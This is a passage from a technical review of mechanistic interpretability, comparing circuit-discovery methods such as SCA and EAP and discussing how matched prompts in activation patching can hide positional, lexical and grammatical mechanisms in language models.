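2. **Decompose each block.** A block is all the heads or all the MLP units in one layer, which makes 24 blocks in a 12-layer model. The 100 averaged gradients form a matrix for each block, and an SVD finds the main directions in which they lie. The method keeps the fewest directions that account for 95% of the total squared size.
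3. **Score each unit.** The score multiplies a number for the block by a number for the unit.

The block's number measures whether its gradients agree across examples:

consistency = ‖average of the 100 gradients, each scaled to length 1‖

If all the gradients point the same way, this is 1. With just two examples, gradients at right angles would give 0.71 and opposite ones would give 0. The unit's number measures how much of the retained directions lies in its own weights:

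share = (sum of the squared entries that belong to the unit) / (number of parameters in the unit)

Dividing by the number of parameters stops large MLP matrices from ranking highly just because they are large. The query and key matrices aren't part of any unit, so the score measures what information a head moves but only indirectly measures which positions it attends to.

SCA sums over positions inside the gradient, so the contribution of each position can't be recovered afterwards. Its scores don't show whether a head matters at the second "John" or at the last token, and contributions from different positions can cancel, as they do in summed EAP scores.

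Averaging removes less of the effect of wording on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues compared the distance between gradients for paraphrases of the same example with the distance between gradients for different examples. The first distance was 0.13 times the second for a simple choice between "is" and "are", 0.57 times for the Mary-and-John task and 0.81 times for questions about coloured objects. Rewording a question about coloured objects therefore changed the gradient almost as much as asking a different one.

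### How SCA compares with EAP

Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The tasks cover the Mary-and-John sentences, two versions of Greater-Than, three of subject-verb agreement, facts about capitals and famous people, pronouns, and coloured objects. They ranked the attention heads by each method, patched progressively more heads from the top of each ranking, and measured how quickly the task metric changed.

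In GPT-2 small, SCA performed about as well as EAP and its variants on nine tasks. But on gendered pronouns, people's professions and the version of Greater-Than about prices, it needed the top 20 to 40 heads to reach a level that EAP-IG reached with 5 to 15.

The results in Pythia were more mixed. SCA was comparable on six tasks, slower on three and erratic on coloured objects. On both versions of Greater-Than, all the methods, including random rankings, gave unstable results. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small gap between clean and corrupted scores, which the metric divides by.

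They also compared the rankings with the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The top ten heads in both the SCA and EAP-IG rankings all belonged to the circuit. Over the whole ranking, SCA's average precision was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods and about 0.18 for chance. SCA fell behind most between ranks 15 and 50, where it missed Duplicate Token Heads and others that act early in the circuit. It is therefore good at finding the heads that write the answer but worse at recovering the earlier steps that lead to it.

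### General machinery

Comparing a clean prompt with a corrupted one cancels out whatever the two have in common. Without a corrupted prompt, the circuit also includes the parts of the model that handle grammar, join up split words or track the previous token. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 predicts "Mary" rather than "John" has to separate those parts from the ones specific to that prediction.

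The extra components in a single-prompt graph are sometimes useful. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example about Merkel and Biden, they can include the ones that represent "the answer is a country", which patching would miss.

Zhang and colleagues separate general from specific components by comparing tasks instead of prompts. They look for general units, which score highly on many tasks and have main gradient directions that agree across tasks. In GPT-2 small, nine such units improved performance on all 12 tasks in a separate test, and the heads among them were in the first three layers. Six of the seven heads that the method assigned only to the Mary-and-John task were in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Comparing tasks requires no token alignment, but it does require a collection of other tasks, and the choice of tasks affects which units count as general.

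### Putting graphs from different prompts together

A graph from one prompt has exact token positions, but to describe a task, a researcher has to combine graphs from many prompts and must again align positions across them.

Researchers usually compare graphs from different prompts by ignoring token positions. Ferrando and Voita count how often each head appears. Franco and colleagues list the heads, edges or signals in each graph and measure how much two lists overlap, which was enough to show that GPT-2 small's graphs fall into groups by name order. But these methods don't distinguish a head that acts at the second "John" in one sentence from the same head acting at a comma in another. Keeping the positions would require labelled spans or another record of each token's role.

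Testing a circuit can also bring back the need to align positions. Arora and colleagues treat a neuron at each position as a separate node and ablate a node by setting it to its mean over the dataset, so they rely on their templates to keep the positions aligned.

### Tests that still use corrupted prompts

SCA ranks heads without corrupted prompts, but Zhang and colleagues need them to test the ranking. Their paper describes the test as noising in one passage and denoising in another, and both methods copy activations between a clean and a corrupted prompt. They had templates written for the paraphrases and checked that the two versions of each one differed only in the words the task changes. Building the test data therefore took at least as much care as building an ordinary patching dataset.

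Arora and colleagues likewise report results on MIB, which replaces activations with ones from corrupted prompts. Part of the evidence for Information Flow Routes and ACC++ is that their circuits overlap with ones other researchers found by patching. By that measure, a general-purpose head that the model needs counts as a mistake if patching couldn't detect it.

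## What matched prompts can hide

A patching experiment can distinguish between explanations only if they predict different results for its prompts. Matching the role of every token makes a pair of prompts easy to patch, but it also holds constant some things the model may use, such as an item's place in a list or a word's place in a sentence.

### Retrieval by order and by name

Suppose a prompt lists what four people love (Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea) and ends with a question about what Tim loves. The model might find the answer by locating the fourth pair in the list, or the pair that contains "Tim". Patching in activations from a prompt with the same list and a question about Ann would not show which method it uses. If the answer changes from "tea" to "ale", the patched activations could have specified either "the first pair" or "Ann's pair", because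 Ann comes first in both prompts.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated these explanations by changing the list as well as the question:

| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
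| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the residual vector at the last token of the corrupted prompt into the clean run. What the model then answers depends on what that vector contains:

| What the patch carries | Answer with the same list | Answer with the changed list |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the pair (positional mechanism) | ale | jam |
| The name in the question (lexical mechanism) | ale | ale |
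| A pointer to the answer's own token (reflexive mechanism) | ale | pie |

Both pairs of prompts use the same template, so both would pass a check on length and sentence frame, but only the changed list distinguishes the three mechanisms.

The reflexive mechanism exists because attention can't read from later positions. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't include information about tea, so a model asked "Who loves tea?" can't search for a name that has "tea" stored with it. Instead, the vector for "tea" holds a pointer back to "Tim", which the model retrieves and uses to find the name.

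Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to check that the patch carried a pointer to the answer and not the answer itself. They changed the corrupted prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the clean prompt. When they patched the same layer as before, the model didn't output "cod", which is consistent with a pointer to a token that wasn't there. When they patched one layer later, it did output "cod", so the model was able to give an answer that wasn't in its prompt.

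The main experiments used lists of 20 groups and nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2 2B, the positional mechanism determined the answer for groups at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from groups near the one it pointed to, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly there. The other two mechanisms compensated. The reflexive one mattered most when the question asked for the first item in a group, and the lexical one when it asked for the last.

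Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a simple model of the scores that the language model gives to each group i:

score(i) = w · bell(i) + [lexical weight if i = l] + [reflexive weight if i = r]

Here l and r are the groups that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The function bell(i) is a bell curve centred on the group that the positional mechanism points to, and the curve can be wider for groups in the middle of the list. The researchers fitted the weights to patching results from Gemma-2 2B on a task about musicians, then compared predicted and actual probabilities on combinations they had held out:

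| Model of retrieval | Similarity to the real probabilities |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

The measure is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole probability distributions, so 0.95 doesn't mean the model predicted 95% of answers correctly. The last row represents the view that prevailed before this study. It does worse than assuming every group is equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group and is often wrong.

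In another experiment, the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same item as one of the other mechanisms. Gemma then consistently gave that item as its answer. Someone who used only prompts like these could conclude that the model retrieves by order, and none of their results would contradict that. The experiment demonstrates this risk, but it may not explain why earlier researchers favoured the positional mechanism. Some of them used lists of only two or three groups, and the positional mechanism works much better in short lists.

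The remedy is to vary the roles, which can be done with templates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built all their prompts from templates and chose the contents so that the explanations would predict different results. They also tried choosing at random from 12 phrasings for each group, which didn't change the pattern. Adding filler such as "this is a known fact" between groups had little effect at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except in the first group. The researchers could vary the prompt's length in these ways because they patched only the last token.

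### How the mixture varies between models

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of test on 22 models and 29 tasks. Thirteen of the models apply rotary position encoding the same way in every layer. The other nine are hybrids, which vary the encoding between layers. Some hybrids have no position encoding in the layers that can attend to the whole prompt.

The positional mechanism accounted for more answers than either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism in all 13 standard models, but in none of the hybrids. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, its share was 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B, a hybrid. But the least positional standard model was close to the most positional hybrid, with ratios of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined of 0.59 and 0.53.

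These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also tested three small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings apart from attention and position encoding. Enouen and Galhotra trained linear classifiers on the activations at each answer token to predict the token's place in the list and the object that went with it.

| Design | Positional ratio | Place in list | Object |
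|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding and full attention in every layer | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Rotary encoding in every layer, half the layers attend only to nearby tokens | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| As above, but no position encoding in the full-attention layers | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Limiting attention in half the layers did not reduce reliance on position, but doing so and also removing the position encoding from the other layers did. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this design makes it harder for a model to work out an item's place in a long list. The classifiers support this, but they show what information is available at those tokens, not how the model uses it.

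The three designs also had different strengths. The third model scored 80.8% at returning several values for one key from a long text, while the first scored 35.0%. The first did better at choosing the right key from four that shared two of their four words, scoring 84.6% to the third's 57.4%. A matched pair on which order and name predict the same answer would not reveal a difference that may well affect what a model can do.

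### Information that never varies

Matched pairs also hold absolute position constant. This is why patching missed the purely positional edge in the compiled character-counting transformer that Miller and colleagues studied.

Arthur Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit when they compared three automatic methods. The methods all used activations from another input, or approximated doing so, and none fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score individual edges and left the positional edge out of the correct circuit, all three methods got a perfect score.

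This is the clearest demonstrated case of a missed edge, because the researchers could read the program. Leaving the edge out is reasonable if the question is how the model counts characters given that it has their positions, but it is an error if the goal is to find everything the computation needs.

Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Mary-and-John task. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name next, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name the model predicts.

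A different matched pair could also reveal the first part. For example, "John gave a drink to" calls for a name, while "John had a drink of" calls for something like "water". Both phrases have the same number of words and the same parts of speech, so patching between them could find components that track the kind of word needed. The metric would have to compare names with drinks instead of Mary with John. No matched pair can reveal the effect of absolute position, because changing a token's index would break the match.

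Zero ablation is harder to interpret in a trained model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for a copying task and found that zeros reduced accuracy to near chance in their larger models. After such a failure, the component may have carried necessary information that never varies, or the zeros may have disrupted later layers. Hidden positional edges are plausible in ordinary language models, but this experiment doesn't show how common they are.

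### Word order and grammar

If every sentence has the form "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word. A researcher who patches that position can't tell whether the model represents "spy" as the second word or as the subject.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the difference by editing activations instead of copying them. They approximated the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as a sum of terms, one for each word in a particular role. To move an adjective, they subtracted the term for the adjective in its old role and added the term for its new one at every affected token and layer.

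In one task, the model had to rewrite sentences in the present tense. These are the outputs for two sentences before and after an edit:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian |
| Sentence B | The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian |

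In both sentences, "popular" moves from the fifth word to the eighth. In A, it leaves the phrase attached to the subject and ends up describing the object. In B, it starts by describing the object and moves into a phrase attached to the object. If the model tracked only word order, the edit made for A should also work on B, and vice versa.

McCoy and colleagues tried all four combinations of sentence and edit, for phrases like "behind the tutor" and for relative clauses like "who the professor stops". They did the same for a task in which the model had to put sentences into the passive. Each cell gives two success rates, the first for sentences like A and the second for sentences like B:

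| Task, structure and direction | Right edit | Other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense, phrase, adjective moves later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Present tense, phrase, adjective moves earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Present tense, clause, adjective moves later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
| Present tense, clause, adjective moves earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Passive, phrase, adjective moves later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
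| Passive, phrase, adjective moves earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Passive, clause, adjective moves later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Passive, clause, adjective moves earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |

The wrong edit almost never worked for phrases, which is strong evidence that the model was using grammatical structure. With relative clauses, it worked more than half the time in some cases, so word order may play some part.

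In another experiment, however, they approximated the activations at the full stop after sentences with varied structures, and roles based on word order fitted much better than grammatical ones in all seven language models they tested. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model uses one kind of role everywhere, or tell which kind it is using from sentences that all have the same structure.

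The edits to sentences A and B show that the distinction matters in a real model and that a fixed frame hides it, though they don't overturn any particular patching study. McCoy and colleagues still went back to fixed frames to test whether their approximation would work for a word in a role it had never had in the fitting data. They did this because it is hard to withhold one word-role combination from varied sentences if a model mixes word order with grammar.

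### Different prompts, different circuits

A single frame may also show only one of several ways a model performs a task. Franco and colleagues used ACC++, their method for tracing what causes each head to attend where it does, to compare circuits for individual Mary-and-John prompts. The circuits fell into distinct clusters, which depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on finer details of wording in Pythia-160M.

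The difference was partly in the signals the heads received. A head could appear in several clusters but respond to different signals in each, and Franco and colleagues interpret these as different ways of identifying the indirect object. They had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether the description fit text that strongly activated the signal better than it fit random text. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The comparison of mechanisms therefore relies on descriptions that cover only some of the signals.

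They found a similar pattern when they gave the task in four languages. The circuits reused many of the same components, but the signals often differed by language, and circuits for related languages tended to be more alike.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* had already reported something similar for GPT-2 small. This 2024 study built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and compared two sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. The features agreed closely with the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but the circuits for the two sentences differed subtly. Someone who studies only the ABBA order could miss such differences, even if every prompt pair is perfectly matched.

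### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits can contain different edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence like A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, and should continue with D. Four conditions each used words from a different band, grouped by how common they were in the training data, and a fifth sampled words by their frequency. The researchers used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

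They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges found in either:

| Pythia model | Same band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Much of the difference between circuits came from rerunning the search on a fresh sample. In the three largest models, even two circuits from the same band shared less than half their edges. Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less, which isn't enough to conclude that models process rare and common words differently.

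To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges unique to one band to the edges that appeared in every condition. Extra edges specialized for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words, but the average benefit to other conditions was 81% to 97% of the benefit to the band the edges came from. A core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

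Transfer between bands was imperfect. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contained most of the edges in the common-word ones.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and using memorised answers. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. In those models, the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

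This is a good reason not to treat every cluster of circuits as a separate mechanism, but it doesn't settle the question for the Mary-and-John task. All the copying prompts had the same 21-token layout, so the experiment varied only the words. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all positions at once, and Bayat Makou and colleagues explicitly leave out differences between token positions. Two circuits with the same edges could still use them at different positions.

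Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another. A researcher could test this by adding the edges unique to ABBA prompts to the edges shared by both orders, then checking whether the added edges help with BABA prompts as much as they help with ABBA prompts. If they did, the two circuits would probably be variants of one mechanism. The different signals suggest that the circuits might not be variants, since two heads can exchange different information along the same edge. Separate mechanisms for different name orders are plausible but not established.

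### Words that take several tokens

Using only single-token words could hide how a model assembles a word from its pieces. McCoy and colleagues avoided words that GPT-OSS splits into several tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues used only tokens that are whole words, to keep word fragments from confounding their comparison of rare and common words. Neither group compared single-token words with multi-token ones, so their experiments on structure and copying can't show whether the restriction hides anything about how words are assembled.

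The drug-name study by Mo and colleagues better shows what such lists may leave out, since patching had its strongest early effect only after the model had processed all the pieces of a name. But that study also used matched prompts, so matching alone doesn't rule out longer words.

Nobody in these studies found a circuit with single-token words and then showed that it failed on multi-token ones. A direct test would run a known circuit on names of one, two and three tokens and look for the length at which its faithfulness drops.

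### Information held at punctuation

Punctuation can carry far more information than its role in the sentence suggests. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop that followed it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it recovered every word in the right order for every layer they tried in all seven models. It typically recovered more than 85% of word lists and more than half of complex sentences. The information is therefore present at the full stop, but the models may not use it.

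In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether models depend on punctuation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Then, one layer at a time, they set to zero either the activations at full stops and question marks or all the other activations.

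In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers, compared with one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark was sufficient by itself, perhaps because it comes at the end of the prompt, where the model can gather what it needs for its answer. The full stops were necessary in the first five layers, which is harder to explain by position.

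Chauhan and colleagues got more direct evidence from a patching experiment. They copied the activation at the full stop after "Ben is purple" to the full stop after "Dave is nice", then asked whether Ben was purple. In GPT-2, the patch was most effective at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it produced the expected answer about 60% of the time at layer 4, and about 20% of the time in earlier and later layers. It had almost no effect in Gemma.

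In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, patching the words of the first sentence became much less effective by the layer where patching the full stop worked best. This is consistent with the models moving information from the sentence to the full stop. But this may not hold generally, because results differed between models and all three had been fine-tuned on the task.

Researchers can still find such effects with matched prompts. The two sentences about Ben and Dave match, and the full stop is in the same place in both. But researchers may miss these effects if they patch only positions chosen in advance. The five roles that Wang and colleagues tracked don't include the comma, and the human schema that Haklay and colleagues used puts the comma in the same span as "to the store". If the comma had a separate effect there, neither choice would show it clearly. Such a miss is only plausible, because the TransformerLens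 sweep over every position showed little effect at the comma for the change it tested. Patching the punctuation separately would be sensible in prompts with several sentences.
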